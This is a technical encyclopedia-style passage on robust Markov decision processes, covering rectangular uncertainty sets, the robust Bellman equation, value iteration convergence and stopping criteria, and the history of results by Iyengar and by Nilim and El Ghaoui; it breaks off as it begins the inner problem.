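# Robust value iteration and robust policy iteration for Markov decision processes with rectangular uncertainty

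## Markov decision processes with rectangular uncertainty

Robust value iteration and robust policy iteration are algorithms for planning a long series of decisions when the planner knows only limits on the probabilities of what happens next. Both work on a model called the robust Markov decision process. The planner looks for the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected reward under the worst probabilities the limits allow. Nilim and El Ghaoui and, independently, Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, worked out the theory in technical reports whose journal versions appeared in 2005. Their algorithms come as close to the optimal value as the user asks. Much of what is known about whether a computer can find that value exactly in a reasonable time dates only from 2026.

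### The ordinary model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice. At each step, the decision maker sees the current state $s$, picks an action $a$, moves to a random next state $s'$, and collects a reward $r(s,a,s')$. The distribution of the next state, $p(\cdot\mid s,a)$, depends only on the current state and action. The sets of states and actions are finite here.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking actions. In full generality it may consult the whole history and may randomise. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, and a deterministic one never randomises. Rewards shrink by a discount factor $\gamma<1$ with each step into the future, so the value of a policy from state $s$ is

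$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

Maximising this directly looks hopeless, since an action matters both for what it earns now and for where it leads. The Bellman equation deals with the second part by attaching a single number to each state:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

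This system has exactly one solution, the optimal value. A policy that takes a maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting state, and no policy with memory does better. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves these results by showing that the right-hand side rises when $V$ rises and shrinks distances between value estimates by the factor $\gamma$.

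We use a small example throughout. A machine is either in good order (state G) or broken (state B), and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. In G the operator can run the machine at full speed or run it carefully. In B the only action is to repair it.

| State | Action | Reward | Probability that the next state is G |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | run | 10 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| G | careful | 8 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
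| B | repair | 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The next state is B with the remaining probability. Suppose first that the operator ignores the ranges and uses their midpoints, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5. Repair then gives $V(B)=0.9\,(0.5\,V(G)+0.5\,V(B))$, so $V(B)=\tfrac{9}{11}V(G)$. Substituting this into $V(G)=10+0.9\,(0.8\,V(G)+0.2\,V(B))$ gives about 75.3 for always running. The same calculation gives about 73.9 for "careful", so at the midpoints the operator should run the machine hard.

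### The worst-case objective

Transition probabilities usually come from data, and the data leave room for error. A planner who solves the MDP for the point estimates gets a policy tuned to numbers that are slightly wrong, and the damage can be out of proportion to the mistake. The robust approach replaces each distribution $p(\cdot\mid s,a)$ by an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, the collection of next-state distributions that the planner considers possible. An imagined opponent, by convention called nature, then picks from these sets so as to make the decision maker's reward as small as possible. The robust value of a policy is its expected discounted reward under nature's worst choices, and the optimal robust value is the best that any policy achieves:

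$$V^{*}(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

Nature chooses the transition probabilities from the uncertainty sets after seeing the policy. This assumption is pessimistic, but if the planner builds the sets from data so that they contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the robust policy's true value is at least its computed worst-case value with at least that confidence.

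The robust policy earns less than the ordinary policy when the estimated probabilities are correct. Iyengar measured this loss on randomly generated stopping problems with 100 or 200 states, where the decision maker chooses when to stop and collect a reward. With uncertainty sets at the 95% confidence level, the robust policy lost about 15% under the estimated probabilities, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy. Iyengar attributes the small loss to the two policies differing in only a few states. The results come from three simulation runs, which Iyengar calls preliminary.

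The whole computation depends on how nature's choices in different states relate to one another, which the model so far leaves open. If the sets may link transitions out of different states in arbitrary ways, evaluating even one fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method. Grand-Clément gives a short proof in which nature, to minimise the reward, has to find a route through a network that visits every node once and returns to its start.

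### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

Rectangularity is an independence assumption that makes the computation tractable. An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if nature chooses transition probabilities separately for each state-action pair, so that no choice restricts another. Formally, the set of all transition functions available to nature is the Cartesian product of the sets $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. The name reflects the fact that in a rectangle, unlike a disc, the value of one coordinate does not affect the range of the other. A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, keeps nature's choices separate across states but lets its choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other.

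Iyengar's proof shows where independence enters. Take a problem with a finite number of steps, fix a policy, and stand at some step in state $s$. Nature's remaining plan has two parts: the distribution $p$ for the transition about to happen, and a plan $\bar P$ for everything afterwards. The worst case is a minimum over pairs $(p,\bar P)$. Under rectangularity every $p$ goes with every $\bar P$, so nature can settle the two parts one after the other. The immediate reward does not depend on $\bar P$, and therefore the minimum over $\bar P$ can move past it, inside the expectation:

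$$\min_{(p,\bar P)}\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}[\text{later rewards}]\big]=\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[r+\gamma\min_{\bar P}\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}[\text{later rewards}]\Big].$$

This step uses independence twice. The choice of $p$ must not narrow the later options, and the worst continuations from different next states must be compatible, because the inner minimum is now taken separately for each next state. The bracket then contains the robust value of the policy from the next state onward.

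The decision maker's side follows from two inequalities. Replacing the policy's continuation value with the best possible one can only raise the expression, so the optimal value is at most the resulting expression. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the decision maker can also follow today's action with a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best continuation value from every state, so the optimal value is at least the resulting expression minus $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary, the optimal value equals the resulting expression.

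The decision maker may also randomise over actions. If it plays action $a$ with probability $q(a)$, nature minimises the sum $\sum_a q(a)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[r+\gamma V]$. When each action has its own uncertainty set, nature can minimise each term separately, and the result is a weighted average of the actions' worst-case values. An average never exceeds its largest term, so some single action does at least as well as any mixture. Only this step needs full (s,a)-rectangularity. Under s-rectangularity, nature's choices for different actions may be linked, so the terms cannot in general be minimised separately, and a mixture can be strictly better than any single action.

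Working backwards from the last step, the value at each step depends on the current state alone, so memory gives no advantage either. With an unlimited horizon and discounting, the same recursion holds with one function $V$ on both sides:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

This is the robust Bellman equation. The map that takes an estimate $V$ to the right-hand side is the robust Bellman operator, and the minimisation over a single set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the inner problem. As in the ordinary case the map is a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution. That solution is the optimal robust value, and some stationary deterministic policy attains it from every state at once. (If a set is not closed, nature may only approach its minimum, and an infimum takes its place.)

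In the machine example a working machine is worth more than a broken one, so nature always picks the lowest probability of reaching G: 0.7 for "run", 0.9 for "careful" and 0.4 for "repair". Repair then gives $V(B)=\tfrac{18}{23}V(G)$. Starting from G, always running is worth about 63.0 and always being careful about 66.9. Being careful is therefore worth 3.9 more than running in the worst case, although it is worth 1.4 less at the midpoints.

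### What independence costs

A rectangular model assumes that the uncertain probabilities vary independently, which can be false. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is tossed twice, with no discounting, and pays 1 for heads on the first toss and 1 for tails on the second. If $b$ is the probability of heads, the expected total is $b+(1-b)=1$ for every $b$. A rectangular model gives each toss its own bias, so in the worst case the first toss never lands heads, the second always does, and the total is 0. Narrower limits on the bias reduce this error but don't remove it. If the bias is between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected total is still 1, but the rectangular model gives a worst case of 0.8. A player relying on that model would wrongly accept a sure 0.9 instead of playing.

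Iyengar makes the same point with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the decision maker first learns whether it is green and later learns its colour. The unknown share of blue balls determines the probabilities at both stages, but rectangularity lets this share take a different value at each stage. If the share can be anywhere from 0 to two thirds, Iyengar's formula for the combined model allows the probability of red to be anything from one ninth to 1, although exactly a third of the balls are red.

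How much this matters depends on the source of the uncertainty. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, single out applications in which a few common factors drive the transitions in many states. Their smallest case generalizes the coin example. Two states share one unknown distribution $w$ from a set $\mathcal{W}$, so the only possible pairs are $(w,w)$, but the smallest rectangular set containing them is $\mathcal{W}\times\mathcal{W}$, which also includes all the mismatched pairs. They propose sets in which the factors vary independently while the states that depend on them stay linked, and they still obtain an efficient recursion for these sets.

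That result is compatible with a theorem in Grand-Clément's notes, although the two seem to conflict. The theorem says that, for a closed uncertainty set, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct optimal value for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution only if the set's convex hull (the set together with all averages of its members) is (s,a)-rectangular. It covers rewards that depend on the next state, whereas the rewards of Goyal and Grand-Clement depend only on the current state and action. With their kind of reward, the same shared distribution is worst for both states, namely the one with the lowest expected next value, so nature gains nothing from the mismatched pairs. In the coin game, nature does gain from a mismatch because the game rewards opposite outcomes at its two stages. A planner who needs one method that works for all rewards has to assume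 at least rectangularity.

### Choosing once or choosing afresh

An infinite horizon raises another problem because the process can return to the same state many times. Iyengar distinguishes a dynamic adversary, which chooses again from $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ at each visit to $(s,a)$, from a static adversary, which chooses once and keeps that choice. The derivation above assumes a dynamic adversary, but a planner with imperfect estimates of fixed probabilities faces a static one. In Iyengar's routing example, the dynamic model is reasonable for a road network, where conditions may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, but less so for a data network, where packets return long before conditions change.

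For stationary policies the distinction makes no difference to the value. This is Iyengar's Lemma 3, and the argument is short. A dynamic adversary can do everything a static one can, so its worst case is at least as bad. Conversely, take the robust value $V^{\pi}$ of a stationary policy against the dynamic adversary, and in each state note a distribution that attains the minimum in

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s))}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[r(s,\pi(s),s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

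Suppose a static adversary always uses these distributions. The policy then runs in an ordinary Markov chain, whose value solves the same equation without the minimum. $V^{\pi}$ also solves that equation, which has only one solution, so the two values are equal. If the adversary can only get within $\varepsilon$ of each minimum, the values differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which can be made as small as one likes. In the machine example, an adversary who could change the reliability of careful running each day would still set it to 0.9 every day.

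Iyengar draws two further conclusions from the lemma, and both go too far. The first is that the problems with rectangularity disappear if the decision maker uses only stationary policies. The lemma resolves only the problem of repeated visits to the same state-action pair. A static adversary can still choose the transition probabilities for each pair without regard to the others. This causes the problem in the coin game, where the player has no decisions to make and the only policy is stationary.

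For (s,a)-rectangular sets, a stationary policy achieves the best worst-case value even against a static adversary, although the decision maker could learn the fixed probabilities along the way. Suppose the adversary fixes, for every state-action pair, the distribution that solves the inner problem at $V^{*}$. In the resulting ordinary MDP, $V^{*}$ satisfies the Bellman equation, so no policy earns more than $V^{*}$, with or without memory. Grand-Clément states the general result as a duality, in which the value is the same whether the adversary or the decision maker commits first. Learning does help when the fixed probabilities are milder than the worst ones, but this gain does not raise the worst-case value.

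### Work before 2005

The model is much older than the 2005 papers. Satia and Lave introduced it in 1973, building on Satia's 1968 thesis. Their sets would now count as (s,a)-rectangular, and they used an early form of policy iteration. White and Eldeib returned to imprecise transition probabilities in 1994. In 2000, Givan and colleagues published work on interval MDPs, in which each transition probability lies between two given bounds, as in the machine example. Bagnell and colleagues showed in 2001 that for convex sets and stationary policies the static and dynamic models have the same optimal policies. Iyengar's lemma extends this result to non-convex sets and to the value of every stationary policy. Iyengar criticized this literature for taking the sets as given, without a way to build them from data, and for overlooking the independence assumption that the recursion depends on.

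### What it means to solve the problem

In the machine example, the optimal robust value from G is exactly $736/11$, or about 66.9. An exact algorithm returns this fraction or a policy that attains it. An approximate algorithm returns an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy, whose robust value is within a user-chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in every state. An exact answer requires uncertainty sets with an exact finite description. The standard case is a polytope, a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients. For example, the interval from 0.7 to 0.9 is defined by two inequalities.

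An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some polynomial in the length of the input, counting the digits of all the numbers. Linear programming, the maximisation of a linear function under linear inequalities, is the classic example of a problem that can be solved in polynomial time. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, states the bound for linear programming as a polynomial in the number of variables, the number of inequalities and the number of bits needed to write the coefficients. An ordinary MDP can be written as a linear program of modest size, so it can be solved exactly in polynomial time.

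An algorithm meets the stricter standard of being strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations has a polynomial bound in the numbers of states, actions and constraints alone, regardless of how many digits the data have, and its intermediate numbers stay of polynomial length. For example, writing a probability to fifty decimal places makes each multiplication slower but does not increase the number of multiplications.

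Many bounds in this field contain the term $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it matters whether the discount factor $\gamma$ is part of the input or fixed. The term is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and a million at $\gamma=0.999999$, which takes only five more digits to write. Each further 9 multiplies the term by ten, so a running time proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$ is exponential in the input length when $\gamma$ is part of the input. A result "at a fixed discount" treats $\gamma$, and therefore this term, as a constant. One example is Ye's 2011 theorem on ordinary MDPs, which Goyal and Grand-Clement cite for the fact that policy iteration is strongly polynomial at a fixed discount.

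As Pérez points out, the early polynomial-time results for robust MDPs hold both $\gamma$ and the precision $\varepsilon$ constant and bound the number of steps needed to reach an $\varepsilon$-optimal answer. Other results before 2026 found exact solutions, but only for special classes of uncertainty set or for polytopes given as a list of their vertices.

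## Robust value iteration

The optimal robust value appears on both sides of the robust Bellman equation, so it cannot be computed directly from the right-hand side. Robust value iteration starts with a guess for this value and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to update it. In a finite-horizon problem, applying the same update backward from the last step gives the exact optimal robust value.

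### Working backwards from a last step

Suppose the process ends after $N$ decisions and pays a final reward $r_N(s)$ for ending in state $s$. Let $W_n(s)$ be the best worst-case reward from step $n$ onwards. Under rectangularity,

$$W_N(s)=r_N(s),\qquad W_n(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_n(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[r_n(s,a,s')+\gamma W_{n+1}(s')\big].$$

Rewards and uncertainty sets may change from step to step, and $\gamma$ may equal 1. The planner computes $W_{N-1}$, then $W_{N-2}$, and so on down to $W_0$, recording a maximising action for each state and step. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, this requires solving $Nnm$ inner problems, using the methods in the next section.

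A numerical solver usually finds the minimum only to within some tolerance. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui set this tolerance at $\varepsilon/N$ and require that, in terms of rewards, the solver's answer is never above the true minimum and at most $\varepsilon/N$ below it. Each computed value is then a lower bound on the worst-case expected reward of the recorded actions from that step on, so the policy's robust value is at least the computed one. The errors over the $N$ steps add up to at most $\varepsilon$, so the computed value is at most $\varepsilon$ below the optimum. The policy is therefore $\varepsilon$-optimal.

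### Sweeping with a discount factor

A discounted infinite-horizon problem has no last step from which to work backwards, so the algorithm starts from an arbitrary estimate $V_0$ and repeats $V_{k+1}=\mathcal{L}V_k$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the robust Bellman operator, the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation. One application of $\mathcal{L}$ to all the states is called a sweep. If $V_0=0$, then $V_k$ is the optimal robust value of a problem that stops after $k$ decisions, so each sweep lengthens the horizon by one step.

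The first three sweeps of the machine example, starting from zero, are as follows.

| Sweep | Value of "run" in G | Value of "careful" in G | New $V(G)$ | New $V(B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 21.241 | 21.527 | 21.527 | 7.812 |

In the third sweep, for instance, "careful" is worth $8+0.9\,(0.9\cdot16.3+0.1\cdot3.6)=21.527$. An operator with one or two decisions left should run the machine hard, and one with three left should start carefully. From the third sweep on, the maximising action in G is "careful", which is also optimal for the unlimited horizon. At that point both value estimates are still about 45 below the true values, which are about 66.9 and 52.4.

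The chosen action stops changing early because it depends only on the difference between the two values. Careful running lowers the reward by 2 and raises the worst-case chance of staying in G by 0.2, so it is better when $0.9\cdot0.2\,(V(G)-V(B))$ exceeds 2, that is, when the difference exceeds about 11.1. The difference is 10 after one sweep and 12.7 after two, and it converges to about 14.5. Once careful running is chosen, each sweep multiplies the remaining error in the difference by $0.9\,(0.9-0.4)=0.45$, while the error common to both states shrinks only by a factor of 0.9.

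### Why the sweeps converge

Measure the distance between two estimates by their largest disagreement in any state, $\|U-V\|=\max_s|U(s)-V(s)|$. This is the maximum norm. The robust Bellman operator is a $\gamma$-contraction in it:

$$\|\mathcal{L}U-\mathcal{L}V\|\le\gamma\,\|U-V\|.$$

The proof needs two properties of $\mathcal{L}$, and Grand-Clément uses the same two for ordinary MDPs.

- If $U\le V$ in every state, then $\mathcal{L}U\le\mathcal{L}V$. Under each fixed distribution the expected next value is no larger for $U$ than for $V$, and taking minima and then maxima preserves this order.
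- Adding a constant $c$ to $V$ in every state adds exactly $\gamma c$ to $\mathcal{L}V$, because the probabilities in each distribution sum to 1.

By the definition of the norm, $U\le V+\|U-V\|$ in every state. Applying $\mathcal{L}$ to both sides gives $\mathcal{L}U\le\mathcal{L}V+\gamma\|U-V\|$. Exchanging $U$ and $V$ gives the other half of the inequality. Neither step requires the uncertainty sets to be convex, and both remain valid if nature's infimum is not attained.

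Successive sweeps therefore change the estimate less and less, with $\|V_{k+1}-V_k\|\le\gamma^k\|V_1-V_0\|$. In the machine example, the first three changes are 10, 6.3 and 5.227. The bounds have a finite sum, so the estimates converge, and their limit $V$ satisfies $V=\mathcal{L}V$. This solution is unique, because two solutions at distance $d$ would satisfy $d\le\gamma d$, which forces $d=0$.

This fixed point is the optimal robust value $V^*$. To see this, suppose all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. Rewards after the first $k$ decisions then contribute at most $\gamma^kR/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, whatever the decision maker and nature do. The optimal robust value of the infinite-horizon problem therefore differs by at most this amount from that of the $k$-step problem, which equals $V_k$ when value iteration starts from $V_0=0$. This difference vanishes as $k$ grows, so the iterates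 converge to $V^*$.

Since $V^*=\mathcal{L}V^*$, each sweep also brings the estimate closer to $V^*$ by at least the factor $\gamma$:

$$\|V_k-V^*\|\le\gamma^k\,\|V_0-V^*\|.$$

An error of at most $\varepsilon$ is certain once $k\ge\ln(\|V_0-V^*\|/\varepsilon)/\ln(1/\gamma)$. The planner does not know $V^*$ in advance, but for a start from zero its size is at most $R/(1-\gamma)$. Because $\ln(1/\gamma)\ge1-\gamma$, it is enough to take

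$$k\ge\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{R}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}.$$

In the machine example, the actual run takes 83 sweeps to reach an error of 0.01. The contraction bound gives 84 with the true distance of 66.9 and 88 with that distance replaced by $R/(1-\gamma)=100$. The simplified formula gives 93. Each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 22 more sweeps at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 229 at $\gamma=0.99$.

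The contraction bound was also close to the actual number of sweeps in Iyengar's experiments. These used random problems with 500 states, 10 actions, rewards up to 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, and stopped when a sweep changed the estimate by less than $10^{-6}$. If the iteration starts from zero, the bound guarantees that it stops by sweep 154. Robust value iteration took between 151 and 153 sweeps on average, depending on the size of the uncertainty sets, and ordinary value iteration took 153 or 154.

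The argument also works if nature maximises the reward instead of minimising it. Iyengar calls the result the optimistic value. In the machine example it is about 87.7 from G, reached by always running. If the true probabilities lie within their ranges, the best achievable value from G is therefore between 66.9 and 87.7.

### When to stop

A sweep count fixed in advance has to allow for the worst start and the slowest problem. If the process always ends within five decisions, say, a start from zero gives the exact value after five sweeps, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. Iyengar's algorithm therefore looks at how much the last sweep changed. With $V$ for the old estimate and $\tilde V=\mathcal{L}V$ for the new one, it stops as soon as

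$$\|\tilde V-V\|<\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}{4\gamma}.$$

The value error follows from the contraction and the triangle inequality:

$$\|\tilde V-V^*\|=\|\mathcal{L}V-\mathcal{L}V^*\|\le\gamma\|V-V^*\|\le\gamma\|V-\tilde V\|+\gamma\|\tilde V-V^*\|.$$

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives

$$\|\tilde V-V^*\|\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\|\tilde V-V\|<\frac{\varepsilon}{4}.$$

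To get within 0.01 in the machine example, the planner sets $\varepsilon=0.04$, which makes the threshold about 0.0011. The algorithm then stops at sweep 83, with an actual error of 0.0099.

The threshold needs the factor $1-\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the estimates can move towards the answer in very small steps, so they may still be far from it even when a sweep changes them only slightly.

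### The policy read off from the estimate

The planner wants a policy as well as a value. The obvious choice is a greedy policy for $\tilde V$, which in each state takes an action that attains the maximum in $\mathcal{L}\tilde V$. The accuracy of $\tilde V$ alone gives only a weak guarantee for this policy. Grand-Clément shows for ordinary MDPs that if an estimate is within $\eta$ of the optimal value, the greedy policy loses at most $2\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$, and the same proof works in the robust case. With $\eta=\varepsilon/4$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is $4.5\,\varepsilon$.

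The stopping test carries more information than that, because it also limits how much the next sweep could change the estimate. To use this, write $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ for the operator that takes the action $\pi(s)$ in each state instead of maximising. It is a $\gamma$-contraction by the same proof, and its fixed point is the robust value $V^\pi$ of the policy. Two one-sided bounds hold for any estimate $V$ and any number $c\ge0$:

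$$\mathcal{L}V\le V+c\;\Rightarrow\;V^*\le V+\frac{c}{1-\gamma},\qquad \mathcal{L}_\pi V\ge V-c\;\Rightarrow\;V^\pi\ge V-\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first follows from applying $\mathcal{L}$ again, which gives $\mathcal{L}^2V\le\mathcal{L}V+\gamma c\le V+c+\gamma c$. Each further application adds the next power of $\gamma$ times $c$. In the limit, the left side is $V^*$ and the added terms sum to $c/(1-\gamma)$. The second follows in the same way. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses a test of this kind for a fixed policy, with $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ as the largest allowed difference between $\mathcal{L}_\pi V$ and $V$.

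When Iyengar's algorithm stops, $\|\mathcal{L}\tilde V-\tilde V\|\le\gamma\|\tilde V-V\|<(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/4$. The first bound then gives $V^*\le\tilde V+\varepsilon/4$. Suppose the chosen actions fall short of the maximum by at most a slack $\sigma$, so that $\mathcal{L}_\pi\tilde V\ge\mathcal{L}\tilde V-\sigma$. The second bound gives $V^\pi\ge\tilde V-\varepsilon/4-\sigma/(1-\gamma)$. Hence

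$$V^*-V^\pi\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\sigma}{1-\gamma}.$$

An exactly greedy policy loses at most $\varepsilon/2$, and a policy that is greedy to within a slack of $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/2$ loses at most $\varepsilon$. The 2004 revision of Iyengar's technical report allows a slack of $\varepsilon/2$, which is too large by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and calls the resulting policy $\varepsilon$-optimal, leaving the proof to the reader.

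A one-state example shows this. The state has two actions, with rewards 0 and $-\varepsilon/2$, that both lead back to it, and there is no uncertainty. The optimal value is 0, so if the algorithm starts from zero, the first sweep changes nothing and it stops. The second action falls short of the maximum by $\varepsilon/2$, which the report's condition permits. A policy that always takes this action loses $\varepsilon/2$ at every step, for a discounted total of $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. That is $5\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $50\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the corrected slack allows a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon/20$, which rules out the second action.

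The slip is harmless when there are finitely many actions and the inner problems are solved exactly, because the planner can then take the best action. Iyengar's setting also covers infinite action sets, where a best action may not exist. Slack also arises whenever a solver returns approximate minima for the inner problems.

The one-sided bounds can certify a policy long before the values converge. Suppose the next sweep would raise the estimate by at least $c_1$ and at most $c_2$ in every state. By the same reasoning, with signed changes, $V^*$ is at most $c_2/(1-\gamma)$ above the estimate and the greedy policy's value is at least $c_1/(1-\gamma)$ above it, so the policy loses at most $(c_2-c_1)/(1-\gamma)$. In the machine example, the third sweep raises the two values by 5.227 and 4.212, so the bound on the loss is about 10. Each later sweep multiplies the gap between the two increases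 by 0.45. After twelve sweeps, the careful policy is guaranteed to be within 0.01 of optimal, while the value estimates take 83 sweeps to reach that accuracy.

### Approximate minima in the discounted algorithm

In the discounted algorithm, Nilim and El Ghaoui also allow an error of $\delta=(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/(2\gamma)$ in each inner problem, again only on the pessimistic side, and stop when two successive estimates differ by less than $\delta$. An error of $\delta$ in the expected next value changes an action's value by $\gamma\delta=(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/2$, which equals the corrected slack. If the solver errs in every sweep, the discounted errors add up to at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)=\varepsilon/2$. After $k$ sweeps the estimate is therefore within $\gamma^k\|V_0-V^*\|+\varepsilon/2$ of the optimum.

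They state that the policy from the last sweep is $\varepsilon$-optimal, with the proof in a longer report. The one-sided bounds give a slightly weaker guarantee. Let $\hat V$ be the final estimate and $\pi$ the policy that attains the computed maxima in the last sweep. The previous estimate differs from $\hat V$ by less than $\delta$, and the solver's errors in the last sweep lower $\hat V$ by at most $\gamma\delta$. So $\mathcal{L}\hat V\le\hat V+2\gamma\delta$, which gives $V^*\le\hat V+\varepsilon$. Since the errors are pessimistic, $\mathcal{L}_\pi\hat V\ge\hat V-\gamma\delta$, which gives $V^\pi\ge\hat V-\varepsilon/2$. The policy may therefore lose up to $3\varepsilon/2$, and some examples come arbitrarily close to this. Using $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/(3\gamma)$ for both the solver's tolerance and the stopping threshold reduces the bound to $\varepsilon$.

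Errors that vary from sweep to sweep can prevent the algorithm from stopping. Suppose two states always lead to each other and have zero reward, and the solver's answer is $\delta$ too low for one state in even sweeps and for the other in odd sweeps. Each state's estimate then keeps alternating between about 0 and about $-\varepsilon/2$, a change much larger than the stopping threshold, which is $\varepsilon/18$ at $\gamma=0.9$. A real solver is unlikely to err in this pattern, and fixing the number of sweeps in advance avoids the problem. *Robust Modified Policy Iteration*, a later paper, also solves the inner problems to a tolerance and introduces new stopping criteria.

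For uncertainty sets based on statistical likelihood, Nilim and El Ghaoui state that the discounted algorithm takes of order $nm\,(\ln(1/\varepsilon))^2$ operations. With $\gamma$ held constant, one logarithm comes from the number of sweeps and the other from the accuracy of the solver. The count should include another factor of $n$, because each sweep solves $nm$ inner problems and, by their own figure, each problem takes of order $n$ operations times a logarithm. Their count for the ordinary algorithm omits the same factor, so it is still correct that robustness multiplies the number of operations by a term of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

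### Who proved what

Parts of this theory appeared before anyone had proved all of it. According to Iyengar, Satia's 1968 thesis gives the discounted equation for finite problems with convex uncertainty sets but does not explicitly prove that its solution is the robust value. In *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001) used the uncertain model to get lower bounds on performance in problems that are only nearly Markovian. According to Nilim and El Ghaoui, this report states the recursion without proof and makes a general claim of polynomial complexity for convex sets without giving a specific algorithm.

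Nilim and El Ghaoui's first report, from 2002, treated finite-horizon problems, with an application to aircraft routing. Iyengar learned of it while preparing the rival paper for publication and made three objections. The report stated a robust version of the Bellman equation but did not prove that some policy achieves its solution. Its equation agreed with the correct one only for convex uncertainty sets, so it did not cover sets that are a finite list of candidate distributions. It also did not discuss how nature's choices at different steps relate to one another, and Iyengar argued that without such a discussion nobody could claim that a recursion gives the robust value.

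Iyengar's rectangularity theorem, whose proof the previous section traced, supplies the missing assumption. It holds for finite or countably infinite state and action sets and does not require convexity. A second theorem gives the contraction and the fixed point for discounted problems. Iyengar proves it for any restricted collection of decision rules. The case of a single rule, which he describes as new, yields the equation for $V^\pi$ that policy iteration requires. Iyengar writes that the recursion is correct only if rectangularity holds, but the rectangularity theorem shows only that the condition is sufficient.

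By the time of their conference paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui had a different kind of result, which they call perfect duality. It is the duality from the previous section, in which the value is the same whichever side commits first:

$$\max_\pi\min_P\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[\text{total reward}]=\min_P\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[\text{total reward}].$$

The left side cannot exceed the right because the player who moves second has the advantage. The equality implies that a game in which the two players alternate, step by step, has the same value. For infinite-horizon discounted problems, the value also stays the same if either player, or both, must use a stationary policy.

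Over a finite horizon, nature can be weaker if it must keep its transition probabilities fixed than if it may change them. They note that the fixed version seems hard to solve, so they solve the changing version, which gives a safe bound. With discounting, the gap between the two values shrinks at the rate $\gamma^N$. This is because the two versions have equal values over an infinite horizon, and cutting off everything after step $N$ changes either value by at most $\gamma^NR/(1-\gamma)$.

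Two of Iyengar's objections no longer applied, because the duality theorem needs no convexity and a longer report by the same authors had by then given the proofs. The objection about independence still applied. The conference paper starts with a set of whole transition matrices for each action, then replaces each set with the range of every row taken separately. It does not assume that the rows, which belong to different states, vary independently. If they are linked, the recursion can combine rows that do not occur together in any matrix in the set, a mismatch like the one in the coin game. One of the paper's recommended models links the rows by limiting their total likelihood, but the recursion lets each row vary as if it could use up the whole limit alone. The computed value is still a valid lower bound on the reward, but it can be too low.

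The abstracts of the two journal articles divide the credit similarly. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, put duality for possibly non-convex sets first. They also report that in a path-planning example the robust strategy gave a much better worst-case travel time, even with a crude guess at the level of uncertainty. Iyengar (2005) puts rectangularity first and credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with the techniques for building the sets. It also shows that the robust problem is equivalent to a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information, in which the decision maker and nature take turns and each sees every earlier move.

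## Finding the worst transition probabilities for one action

Each sweep of robust value iteration solves one inner problem for every state-action pair. Iyengar's test problems with 500 states and 10 actions therefore required solving 5,000 inner problems per sweep, and more than 750,000 in a full run. Robust planning is practical only if each inner problem takes little more computation than the ordinary calculation it replaces.

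Fix a state $s$ and an action $a$, and write $v(s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')$ for the value of moving to $s'$, with the reward included. The inner problem is

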